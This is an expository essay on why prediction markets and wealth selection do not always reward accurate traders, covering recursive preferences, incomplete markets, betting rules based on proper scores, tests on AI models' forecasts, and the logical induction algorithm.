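Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies two types of trader with recursive preferences. Over broad ranges of plausible parameter values, the less accurate type dominates or both types survive. This happens when risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, so that traders dislike risk more than the standard model would allow given their willingness to shift consumption over time.

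The coin market shows how saving can produce this result. Suppose B and C have a discount factor of 0.95 and bet by Kelly's rule, but now both have an elasticity of 3. The total amount available to spend is constant. If C has nearly all the money, heads costs 60 cents, which B considers too expensive. B expects betting against this mistake to increase its log wealth by 0.0204 a toss.

A trader with an elasticity of 1 would reinvest 95% of their wealth whatever profits they expected. With a higher elasticity, the reinvested fraction is multiplied by

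e^((elasticity − 1) × expected log growth from betting).

For B, this is about 1.04, so B reinvests about 99% of their wealth. B is wrong about the coin and loses about 2% a toss through betting, but the extra saving adds about 4%, so B's wealth grows by roughly 2% a toss relative to C's.

If B has nearly all the money instead, a bet on heads costs 50 cents. C now expects to profit and also saves more, but C is right, so C gains from betting too. C's wealth then grows about 6% per toss relative to B's. Whoever is poorer recovers, so both survive, and the price keeps moving between 50 and 60 cents.

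In this market, B needs an elasticity above about 2 to recover. Borovička's economy also has risk in total output, and he attributes the outcomes to how traders share that risk, speculate against each other and choose how much to save, at prices that change with the distribution of wealth.

B benefits here from being willing to save more when they expect high returns, even if that expectation is mistaken. When B and C both survive, prices never settle at the correct value. When the less accurate type dominates, prices end up reflecting its beliefs.

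### When luck beats skill

In all the markets above with finitely many traders, a trader with wrong beliefs can stay lucky only for a limited time. Massari studies a market with infinitely many traders, where someone is always lucky enough to keep winning.

The main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw, so they know the exact odds. Unskilled traders each believe that the chance of red is fixed, and between them they hold every belief about that chance from 0 to 1. They are all wrong, because the odds change after every draw.

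The skilled traders make the same forecasts as the open-minded learner who considered every possible chance of heads. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti explains why. Drawing from this urn is statistically the same as choosing a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then repeatedly tossing a coin that has that chance of landing heads, where heads stands for red.

One of the unskilled traders already holds the belief that matches the hidden number. Massari calls a trader lucky if their beliefs predict the sequence that occurs about as well as the true probabilities do, even though the probability of this was zero beforehand. Each unskilled trader had zero probability of being lucky, since the hidden number could have been anything, but one of them is certain to be. The lucky trader bets as if they knew the number from the start, while the skilled traders still have to learn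 it.

This alone doesn't let the unskilled group win. Most of its members do badly, and on average the group assigns any sequence of draws the same probability as the skilled traders do. If everyone is a Kelly bettor and equally patient, both groups keep a constant share of total spending.

The result changes when traders are bolder than Kelly bettors, because bolder traders save more when they expect to profit from mispriced bets, and the unskilled traders always expect this. On any sequence of draws, the extra saving by traders close to the lucky one outweighs the losses of the rest. With γ = ½ and equal spending at the start, the skilled group's share of spending after t draws falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t. If 60% of the draws are red, the share is about 15% after 100 draws, 1.7% after 10,000 and 0.17% after a million.

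Surprisingly, attitudes to risk matter in this market even though its total resources are bounded. They matter because each unskilled trader starts with an infinitely small share of the total, so a lucky trader's spending can grow without limit relative to its starting level, much as an investor's can in Yan's growing economy.

A large finite market behaves in nearly the same way. Suppose there are n possible values for the chance of red, one unskilled trader for each value, and n skilled traders who know only that all the values are equally likely. The two groups initially spend equal amounts. The table shows the skilled group's long-run share of spending when everyone has the same γ.

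| γ | 100 possible values | Infinitely many values |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 100% |

So the skilled traders never quite vanish in a finite market, but boldness can leave them with very little.

The price of a bet on the next draw becomes correct even when the skilled traders, who understand the urn, vanish. After many draws, one more ball hardly changes the urn's contents, so the true chance of red settles close to the fraction of red balls drawn so far. The price becomes correct because the lucky trader's fixed belief matches that fraction in the long run.

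Massari proves that skilled traders can vanish in this way only under special conditions. Some group must hold infinitely many different beliefs, its members must be at least as bold as Kelly bettors, and the process must have a long-run parameter that could have taken any value in a continuous range. If a coin's odds are fixed and a group of equally patient traders knows them, that group survives. The more ways the unskilled traders can differ, the bolder they must be to drive out the skilled ones. For example, if each believes that the chance of red depends on the colour of the last ball, and their beliefs cover every combination of the two chances, they need γ below ½.

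A market also can't predict fair coin tosses just by including one trader for every possible sequence of heads and tails. After any number of tosses, some traders would have been right every time, but they would still disagree about the next one. Massari's result doesn't apply to such a market either, because with infinitely many tosses there would be too many different beliefs for an equilibrium to exist.

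## How missing bets and price feedback separate accuracy from profit

The inaccurate traders in the last section survived because of how they saved or how they felt about risk. Inaccurate traders can also survive because of how the market works. An accurate trader profits only if some contract's payoff depends on what they know and they turn their belief into a suitable bet.

### When no contract separates two outcomes

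Suppose tomorrow can be sunny, rainy or snowy, with true chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. Ann has these odds right. Ben is also right about the sun, but he thinks rain has a 10% chance and snow 40%. The market offers only two contracts, one that pays $1 if it is sunny and one that pays $1 if it isn't. As Kelly bettors, Ann and Ben both put half their money on each contract, so they hold identical portfolios and their wealth shares never change.

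With separate contracts for rain and snow, each rainy day would multiply the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by four, and each snowy day would divide it by four. After 40 rainy and 10 snowy days, Ann would be about a billion billion times as rich as Ben.

Ben could even get rich while making this mistake. Suppose Ann puts the chance of sun at 45% and divides the rest between rain and snow in the right proportion. Ben is more accurate about sun, which is the only outcome the market prices, and after 1,000 days he is typically about 150 times as rich as Ann. If separate contracts for rain and snow then become available, snow costs almost 40 cents on the first day, about four times its correct price. Ben loses so much money on his mistake that Ann catches up in about 12 days. But a reasoner that needed a good estimate for snow on the first day would have relied on wealth earned by predicting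 sun.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove a general result of this kind. A trader who chooses well buys each security until its price equals what its payoffs are worth to them, which depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they would value an extra dollar in it. Each security therefore gives one equation in which the unknowns are the trader's probabilities for the outcomes. In a complete market, these equations have a single solution, so anyone who knew the trader's preferences and purchases could work out their beliefs. When there are fewer independent securities than outcomes, many beliefs fit the same prices and purchases.

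If we replace a surviving trader's beliefs with others that fit equally well, the trader buys the same things at the same prices and so still survives. If the market is incomplete again and again, and the conditional probabilities never come close to zero, the new beliefs can stay a fixed distance from the truth forever, whatever the traders' discount factors.

The result shows that survival is compatible with some wrong beliefs, but not all, and the errors may have no effect on prices. Coury and Sciubba therefore add a second result, in which the errors do affect prices. In a simple case, two traders with logarithmic utility receive the same income, either $1 or $2 each round with equal chances. The only security is a bond that pays $1 in the next round whatever happens. One trader knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95. The other has a discount factor of 0.93, so she would want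 to borrow if she knew the odds, but she thinks the chance of the higher income is only 46.8%. Her pessimism makes her want to save more, which exactly offsets her impatience. The two traders value the bond equally, so they never trade, and each lives on their own income forever.

In a complete market, this trader's share of wealth would shrink toward zero, because she is less patient and her beliefs are less accurate. If she corrected her beliefs, she would want to borrow at the old bond price, so that price would have to change. The proof covers pairs of traders who are otherwise identical and differ only slightly in patience.

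### An optimist who outsaves an accurate trader

In these cases the accurate trader merely fails to win, but Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that an accurate trader can also lose. Their 2008 survey gives a simpler version of the counterexample.

Two traders each start with one unit of wealth and have no later income. They can invest only in an asset sold by a third trader. Each unit invested returns 2 units in the next round. The accurate trader knows this, while the optimist always expects a return of 3. Both have a risk aversion of ½ and a discount factor of 1/√8, or about 0.35.

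With these preferences, a trader who expects a return of R wants spending to grow by a factor of R²/8 each round. Spending is a fixed fraction of wealth, so wealth must grow by the same factor. A trader who saves a fraction s expects wealth to grow by a factor of sR, so they choose s = R/8. The accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth, and the optimist saves three eighths.

The asset returns 2 to both traders. The accurate trader's wealth halves each round, as planned. The optimist expects its wealth to grow by an eighth but loses a quarter of it, which is still a smaller loss than the accurate trader's.

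| Round | Accurate trader's wealth | Optimist's wealth | Accurate trader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.237 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1.7% |

The accurate trader cannot profit from the optimist's mistake. If a contract paid only when the return was 3, the accurate trader could sell it to the optimist and keep the money every time. Blume and Easley say that the optimist would then vanish, although this result needs the more complicated 2006 version, in which neither trader rules out what actually happens. They admit that the example is contrived, since they fixed the returns first and then chose the third trader's income to produce them.

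Other incomplete markets eliminate traders for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Beker and Chattopadhyay studied markets with two traders and few assets. As Coury and Sciubba describe their result, under some conditions the two traders cannot both keep their spending above a fixed level, even if they are equally patient and share the same correct beliefs. In Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), by contrast, each trader can bet only on certain groupings of the outcomes, but all of them survive if they are equally patient, have correct beliefs, and each trader's groupings are a finer or coarser version of every other trader's.

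Accuracy regains much of its advantage when traders reinvest all their wealth. Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues (2002) study this case in *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies*, with assets that last one round, in both complete and incomplete markets. One rule divides wealth in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total payout. Suppose an ice-cream company pays 80% of all the money paid out on a sunny day, 30% on a rainy day and 10% on a snowy day, and an umbrella company pays the rest. If the true chances of sun, rain and snow are 50%, 40% and 10%, the ice-cream company's expected share is 53%, so the rule puts 53% of wealth there. A trader who follows this rule eventually owns everything, provided that no asset is redundant and the rule stays sufficiently different from holding a slice of the whole market.

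Even this rule rewards only the knowledge that affects the portfolio. Someone who put the chances of sun, rain and snow at about 56%, 20% and 24% would also invest 53% in the ice-cream company, and would do just as well.

### When the winner depends on the price

A complete market can still fail to favor the most accurate trader if traders change their stakes with the price. Between two Kelly bettors, the more accurate one has the advantage at any price. *Selection in asset markets* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2013) examines traders with other attitudes to risk who look only one round ahead and reinvest everything. Because these traders don't plan their saving, their attitudes to risk affect who survives.

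Suppose a trader has risk aversion γ and believes the chance of heads is p, and heads costs m. The trader divides their money so that

stake on heads / stake on tails = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ) × ((1 − m)/m)^((1 − γ)/γ).

A Kelly bettor has γ = 1, and their stakes don't depend on the price. A bolder trader, with γ below 1, puts more on heads when heads is cheap. A more cautious trader, with γ above 1, puts less on heads when it is cheap, which keeps their stakes closer to the price.

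In one example, a Kelly bettor believes a fair coin has a 25% chance of heads, and a bold trader with a γ of ½ believes it has a 65% chance. The bold trader's belief is closer to the truth, but wealth depends on stakes. The trader whose stake on heads is closer to 50% gains on average.

| Price of heads | Kelly bettor's stake on heads | Bold trader's stake on heads | Who gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
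| 25 cents | 25% | 91% | Kelly bettor |
| 53.5 cents | 25% | 75% | Neither |
| 65 cents | 25% | 65% | Bold trader |

When the Kelly bettor has nearly all the money, heads costs about 25 cents. The bold trader sees a great bargain, bets far too much and loses. When the bold trader has nearly all the money, heads costs about 65 cents, and the bold trader bets more moderately and outperforms the Kelly bettor. Either trader can therefore end up with all the money, and whoever is far enough ahead tends to stay ahead.

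If they start with equal wealth, heads costs about 51 cents, which is almost exactly right. At that price the bold trader puts 77% on heads, so the Kelly bettor has a slight edge despite a much less accurate belief. Bottazzi and Dindo show two simulations from this starting point, one won by the bold trader and the other by the Kelly bettor. The earlier guarantee about the market's log loss still holds, but it compares the market with what traders stake, and the bold trader's stakes can be much worse than their belief.

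In a second example, the beliefs are the same, but the trader at 25% is cautious, with a γ of 2, and the trader at 65% is a Kelly bettor. The poorer trader now gains. When the price is 25 cents, the Kelly bettor's 65% stake is closer to half than the cautious trader's 25%. When it is 65 cents, the cautious trader puts 44% on heads and does better than the Kelly bettor. The advantage switches at about 46.5 cents, and neither trader ever wins. The price keeps moving between the two beliefs, so an observer who saw only the prices might wrongly conclude that the coin's odds kept changing.

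These effects also make it impossible to rank the rules. In two-trader markets, a Kelly bettor who believes the chance of heads is 30% drives out the cautious trader at 25%, and the Kelly bettor at 65% drives out the one at 30%. Yet the Kelly bettor at 65% cannot drive out the cautious trader. Someone choosing a rule for forming beliefs by testing pairs of candidates therefore cannot assume that the winner of one contest would beat every rule the loser had beaten.

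Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, find a second source of instability when traders respond to past prices. Suppose one trader owns everything and normally puts 50% on heads, but lowers that stake by 1.5 percentage points for every cent the last price was above 50, and raises it by the same amount for every cent below. If the price reaches 51 cents, the next prices are 48.5, 52.25 and about 46.6. The swings keep growing because each response is larger than the price change that caused it. With several surviving traders, stability depends on the average strength of their responses, weighted by wealth. Even a rule with the best growth rate at every price can produce a market that never settles.

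Adding a Kelly bettor who knew the odds to these coin markets would make every wrong price unstable, but a reasoner would most need a market when no such trader was already in it.

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes similar patterns in a simpler evolutionary model with only two types, disciplined traders and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Each type's success depends on how common the other is. They coexist permanently if their combined effect on each other is beneficial and each has an advantage when it is rare. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined traders settle at 37.5% of the market. If the types harm each other instead, the same 37.5% can become a tipping point, above which disciplined traders take over and below which they disappear. In the model, technology that makes disciplined trading cheaper, including AI, raises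 the share of disciplined traders but eliminates the others only if the cost advantage is large enough.

The model assumes these payoffs and has no prices, so it shows what would follow if the two types affected each other this way. In Bottazzi and Dindo's examples, the advantages come from actual bets.

### From a belief to a bet

A forecaster can also lose money by choosing the wrong bet, even when their forecasts are better than the market's by a standard measure. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes. The forecaster beats the market on the quadratic (Brier) score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from what happened. The expected penalty increases with the squared distance from the true probabilities, which is 0.918 for the forecast and 0.980 for the prices.

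| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Result of a $1 Kelly bet | $0.80 | $3.20 | $0.40 |
| Result of the quadratic bet, starting with $1 | $0.90 | $1.66 | $1.10 |

The Kelly bet has an expected loss of 28 cents on the dollar. Betting only a fraction of the Kelly amount would reduce the loss but not turn it into a profit, because the proportions of the bet stay the same.

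This happens because the log score tracks the growth of a Kelly bettor's wealth, and by that score this forecaster is worse than the market. The forecast gives only a 4% chance to the outcome that happens 80% of the time, while the market gives it 10%. The forecaster's expected log loss is 2.73, against 2.09 for the market, so repeated Kelly bets would shrink their wealth by about 47% a round. A forecaster can therefore be more accurate than the market by one score and less accurate by another, so the example is consistent with the results about Kelly bettors.

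Gu and colleagues choose the bet to match the score. For the quadratic score, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the forecast minus the price, and sells when the difference is negative. Here the forecaster sells 0.32 contracts on the first outcome, buys 0.44 on the second and sells 0.12 on the third. The expected profit is 14 cents. The expected gain from selling the overpriced first outcome exceeds the expected loss from selling the third.

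The method works for any strictly proper score, meaning one on which a forecaster expects to do best only by reporting their true belief. For the log score, the number of contracts is the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the price. The main theorem says that

expected profit = score advantage over the market + divergence between forecast and price − cost of moving the price.

The divergence is a measure of disagreement that is never negative. For the quadratic score, it is the squared distance between the forecast and the prices. If t stands for the true probabilities, p for the forecast and q for the prices, the theorem without trading costs follows from the identity

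2(p − q)·(t − q) = |t − q|² − |t − p|² + |p − q|².

The left side is the expected profit. In the example, the score advantage of 0.062 and the divergence of 0.078 add up to 0.140. A forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score therefore has a positive expected profit, as long as the cost of moving the price is no greater than the divergence. The forecaster here does worse than the market on the log score, so the bet based on that score has no such guarantee, and it would lose about 49 cents on average.

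A second theorem shows that essentially no other betting rule gives this guarantee, apart from changes such as making every bet larger or adding equal numbers of all the contracts. This restriction is weak with two outcomes, because any sensible rule buys whatever the forecaster considers underpriced, but with three or more the guarantee also depends on the proportions in which the rule buys the contracts.

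A forecaster can also profit without being more accurate than the market. If the true chance of heads is 60% and the price is 50 cents, someone who believes it is 90% is further from the truth than the market is, but they still buy heads and make an average of 10 cents per contract.

The theorems concern expected profit on separate bets, whereas selection by wealth depends on compounding. The forecaster in the three-outcome example would do well on both measures. If they reinvested their wealth and made the quadratic bet at the size shown in the table, their wealth would grow by about 13% a round. Their bets would be exactly those of a Kelly bettor who gave the outcomes probabilities of about 72%, 17% and 11%. Their growing wealth would be evidence for those probabilities, even though the forecaster doesn't believe them.

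### Tests on AI forecasts and with real money

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about events traded on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated each bet at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming the bet would not move those prices. The table gives the returns from quadratic bets for four of the stronger forecasters, as a percentage of the money spent, and splits each return into the theorem's two parts.

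| Model | From score advantage | From divergence | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

GPT-5.5 made money despite being less accurate than the market because it disagreed with the market strongly. Its returns and Gemini's come from one of several versions of the prompt. With full Kelly betting, all of these models would have lost everything except GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have made an enormous but statistically meaningless gain. The researchers attribute the losses to Kelly betting's sensitivity to forecast errors. Other simple rules, such as betting only on the largest disagreements, also did worse than quadratic bets for the three models that beat the market. Most of the 18 models still lost money, and the theorem guarantees nothing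 for a forecaster who is less accurate than the market.

In simulations with artificial forecasters, bets based on the quadratic score earned the most for forecasters who were more accurate than the market. Bets based on the log score lost the least for those who were less accurate, because these bets grow more slowly as the forecaster's disagreement with the market widens.

Gemini 3 also traded on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Much of the profit came from a few trades. Without the three best and three worst, the return was 24%. The agent adjusted its positions every two hours. According to the theory, that strategy requires forecasts that predict the next market price better than the current price does, which is a different skill from predicting the final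 outcome.

One author works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi has an interest in showing that good forecasters can profit there. The paper presents the trial as a test of whether the method works despite fees and limited liquidity, not as evidence of reliable profits.

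## How logical induction builds beliefs from budgeted traders

In the markets above, every bet eventually settles, and money passes from one trader to another. But a proof that would settle a bet on a mathematical sentence may take centuries to find, or may never be found. In the meantime, logical induction determines which traders can still afford to bet by calculating what each trader's holdings would be worth under every answer consistent with the proofs found so far.

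The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe takes a deductive process and a list of traders as inputs and produces a list of prices each day. A deductive process is a program that adds sentences to a finite list of proved sentences every day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

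The other input lists all efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. If the program hasn't produced a valid order within the steps the polynomial allows for that day, it makes no trade. Every entry on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once.

### Traders as formulas

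Each day, a trader supplies a formula instead of a fixed order. The formula gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy at every possible set of prices. A negative number means a sale.

For example, take a slow program that always outputs either 0 or 1. Let A be the sentence "it outputs 0" and B the sentence "it outputs 1", with prices x and y in dollars. Exactly one of them is true, so one share of each is worth $1 in total. An arbitrage trader can order 1 − x − y shares of each. If the prices are 30 and 40 cents, it buys 0.3 shares of each for a total of 21 cents. If the prices add up to more than $1, it sells shares of each instead.

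This trader makes no prediction about what the program will output. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from the usual methods of combining experts, in which every expert makes predictions. A trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge and ignore everything else.

A formula may use current and past prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in the order.

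The theory needs this restriction because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the market posted. A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. If it buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Logical inductors learn to price such sentences very close to 50 cents.

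### What holdings are worth before the proofs arrive

A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence without contradicting anything proved so far. The algorithm checks for contradictions using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so it treats a statement such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" as a single unit. Many plausible worlds are therefore mathematically impossible, but the deductive process hasn't yet shown this.

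Suppose the prices of A and B stay at 30 and 40 cents, so the arbitrage trader buys 0.3 shares of each every day. On day 11, the deductive process proves that exactly one of the sentences is true. Running the program to find out which one may take far longer. The table shows the trader's total gain or loss in each kind of world.

| After day | Neither true | Exactly one true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
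| 1 | −$0.21 | +$0.09 | +$0.39 |
| 10 | −$2.10 | +$0.90 | +$3.90 |
| 11 | ruled out | +$0.99 | ruled out |
| 100 | ruled out | +$9.00 | ruled out |

On day 10, the trader's net worth could be anything from a loss of $2.10 to a gain of $3.90. The proof on day 11 narrows this range to one number, although no share has paid out and nobody knows what the program will output.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, explain why the theory values holdings this way. If shares had value only once someone proved the sentence, prices would reflect whether sentences will be proved, not whether they are true. Shares in a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute would then be worth nothing, and so would shares in its negation, although one of the two sentences must be true. The theory instead values holdings in plausible worlds, and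 in every such world a share in a sentence and a share in its negation are together worth $1.

The post *Market Logic I* points out that prices come to resemble ordinary probabilities only because the theory assumes classical logic. The published version of the theory includes this logic by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft used special arbitrage rules for the same purpose.

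Let Tₙ be a trader's trade on day n, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(Tₙ) be the value of that trade in world W. The trader's total gain or loss in W through day n is then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader exploits the prices if these totals, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

The arbitrage trader above exploits the prices because it never risks losing more than $2.10, while its gains grow by 9 cents a day from day 11. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define "efficient" as polynomial time, partly for mathematical convenience. The criterion could instead cover only linear-time traders, which would give faster but less capable reasoners.

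### Capping what a trader can lose

The algorithm can't follow every trader's orders, because some would lose without limit and cancel out the good traders' gains. A subroutine called the budgeter therefore turns any trader into one that can't lose more than b dollars. It applies two rules on day n.

- If the trader's total was −b or lower in some plausible world on an earlier day, its trade is zero.
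- Otherwise, its trade is Tₙ multiplied by the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day n, of

1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

The denominator b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) is the money the trader has left in world W, including earlier gains there, and −W(Tₙ) is what today's trade would lose in that world. If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the trade is unchanged. If not, the budgeter shrinks the trade until the trader can just afford the loss in the worst world.

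With a budget of $1, the arbitrage trader has lost 84 cents after four days in the world where neither sentence is true. The fifth trade would lose another 21 cents there, but only 16 cents remain, so the budgeter reduces the trade to about 76% of its size. From day 6 on, the trader makes no trades.

The rules imply that the budgeter shrinks a trader's order at most once, because an order that needs shrinking would have taken the trader below −b, and the budgeter permanently blocks its trades from the next day. With a budget of $2, the trader reaches its limit on day 10. On day 11, the proof shows that the world in which the trader ran out of money was impossible, but its trades remain blocked. With a budget of $3, it trades without interference and earns 9 cents a day forever.

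A trader that exploits the prices can lose only a limited amount, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough never to constrain it. But the algorithm cannot determine this budget in advance.

### Combining the traders

The trading firm solves this problem by running every trader with every budget. It gives a weight of 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars, and adds up their trades:

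firm's trade on day n = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (the trade of trader k with budget b).

Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Each trader still has infinitely many copies, one for each budget, but all sufficiently large budgets leave its orders unchanged, so the firm can combine the copies with those budgets into one and calculate the sum.

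The weights add up to 1. Each copy can lose at most its budget multiplied by its weight, and these losses total at most $2, however many bad traders are on the list. If the arbitrage trader is first on the list, the copies with budgets of $3 or more have a combined weight of one eighth. At prices of 30 and 40 cents, they would earn the firm about 1.1 cents a day from day 11 on, and these earnings would eventually exceed the most the other traders could lose.

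The weights never change. In the Kelly markets, a trader who wins automatically gains more influence over the price. In logical induction, a win gives the trader more money to risk, but the trader's formula determines whether it places larger orders.

### Setting prices the firm can't profit from

The market maker takes the firm's combined formula for the day and looks for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting each price:

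adjusted price = max(0, min(1, price + number of shares the firm orders at these prices)).

Adding shares to dollars has no economic meaning, but the rule raises the price of whatever the firm would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the firm's orders are. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that a continuous map from a cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible prices form such a cube, with one dimension for each sentence, so the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

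At those prices, the firm can't profit. If it buys a sentence, the price must already be $1, or the rule would raise it, and if it sells, the price must already be $0, or the rule would lower it. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 can't make a gain in any world.

An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the firm's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. For each list, it checks all of the finitely many assignments of true and false to the sentences traded that day, including contradictory ones. Continuity guarantees that some list of fractions near the fixed point will meet this limit.

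Suppose the arbitrage trader were the only one in the market, with no budget restricting its trades. It trades nothing when the prices of A and B add up to $1. On day 1, prices of 30 and 40 cents would be acceptable, because the trader would gain at most 39 cents and the limit on its gain is 50 cents. On day 2, the limit is 25 cents, so the sum of the prices must be within about 21 cents of $1. By day 10, it must be within about a tenth of a cent of $1.

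This trader constrains only the sum of the two prices, so 50 and 50 cents are as acceptable as 90 and 10, and the market maker posts whichever acceptable pair it tries first. If a second trader orders 0.8 − x shares of A because it assigns an 80% chance to the program outputting 0, the only fixed point is 80 cents for A and 20 cents for B. The arbitrage trader brings B's price in line with the second trader's estimate, even though the second trader never trades B.

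The fixed point is also the reason the budgeter shrinks orders instead of rejecting them. Cancelling any order a trader can't afford can leave no workable price, although Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with this simpler rule and say it makes no difference. Suppose one trader has $1 and always orders two shares of a sentence, while another has enough money to sell 1.5 shares at any price. Up to 50 cents, the first trader can afford its order, and it wants more shares than the second is selling. Above 50 cents, its order is cancelled and only the seller is left. If the budgeter shrinks the order instead, the two trades match at about 67 cents.

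### Why no efficient trader can exploit the prices

Each day, the firm combines the traders' formulas, the market maker finds prices for the combined formula, and those prices become the reasoner's beliefs. The firm's total gain in any world is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds $1.

Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the prices. It appears somewhere on the list, say as trader k. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its total by at most a fixed amount, so it would still exploit the prices after joining late. For some budget b, the budgeter never interferes with it. Since all the other copies together lose at most $2 in any plausible world,

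firm's gain ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (trader's gain) − 2.

If the trader's gain had no upper limit, the firm's wouldn't either. But the firm never gains more than $1, so no such trader exists.

The same inequality limits what each trader can win. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 10 with a budget of $3, this is $24,576. For trader number 100 with the same budget, it is about 3 × 10^31 dollars. The limits for traders far down the list are so high that we can't use them to infer anything about prices in any realistic amount of time.

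Proofs affect prices through the budgeter and through any traders that search for proofs themselves. The market maker doesn't use the list of proved sentences. Suppose A is priced at 40 cents when the deductive process proves it. Anyone who sells a share of A at that price now loses 60 cents in every plausible world, so each budgeted copy of a trader that keeps selling runs out of money. Buyers of A can no longer lose, so their budgets don't limit these purchases. Once the buyers outweigh the sellers at every price below $1, the market maker has to raise the price to almost $1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and hope for a more principled account.

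### Bets that never settle

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, so a trader who buys a share in one for 40 cents will always have a plausible gain of 60 cents and a plausible loss of 40 cents.

A trader can still make a guaranteed profit from these sentences. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a trader buys 10 shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and 10 shares of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The deductive process then proves that at least one of the sentences is true, but will never settle which. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market even though no share ever paid out.

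A trader can exploit prices even when its profit is never certain. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owns would grow without limit. There is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true, and in that world the trader's gains would also grow without limit.

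The price therefore can't tend to zero unless the axioms refute the sentence. By a similar argument, it can't tend to $1 unless they prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. They also show that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its long-run price is at least a constant multiplied by 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence, so the lower bound is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions.

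Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different kind of contract that does settle, by turning each claim into a game. Someone who holds a share in "some number has property P" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in the claim that at least one number on the list has the property. For "every number has property P", an opponent chooses the list, and the holder receives a share in the claim that every number on it has the property. After enough exchanges, the holder has a bet that a computer can settle. Checking claims over larger and larger finite ranges wouldn't work in general. For example, the claim that some number is at least as large as every number is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any limit.

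The prices of these contracts measure how much someone would pay to play the game, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. A trader may be sure that a number with some property exists but not know how to find it, so the contract is worth little to them. Plausible worlds avoid this problem because a share is worth $1 in any world where the sentence is true, whether or not anyone can find an example.

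Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that logical induction ignores the structure of claims about "some" and "every". This is only partly right, because the deductive process eventually proves that if 3 has a property, then some number has it, and the long-run prices are consistent with that. But a general claim may be confirmed for one number after another without the logical inductor ever approaching certainty that it holds for all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limitation because no computable method can approach certainty about every true general claim and also be coherent in the limit.

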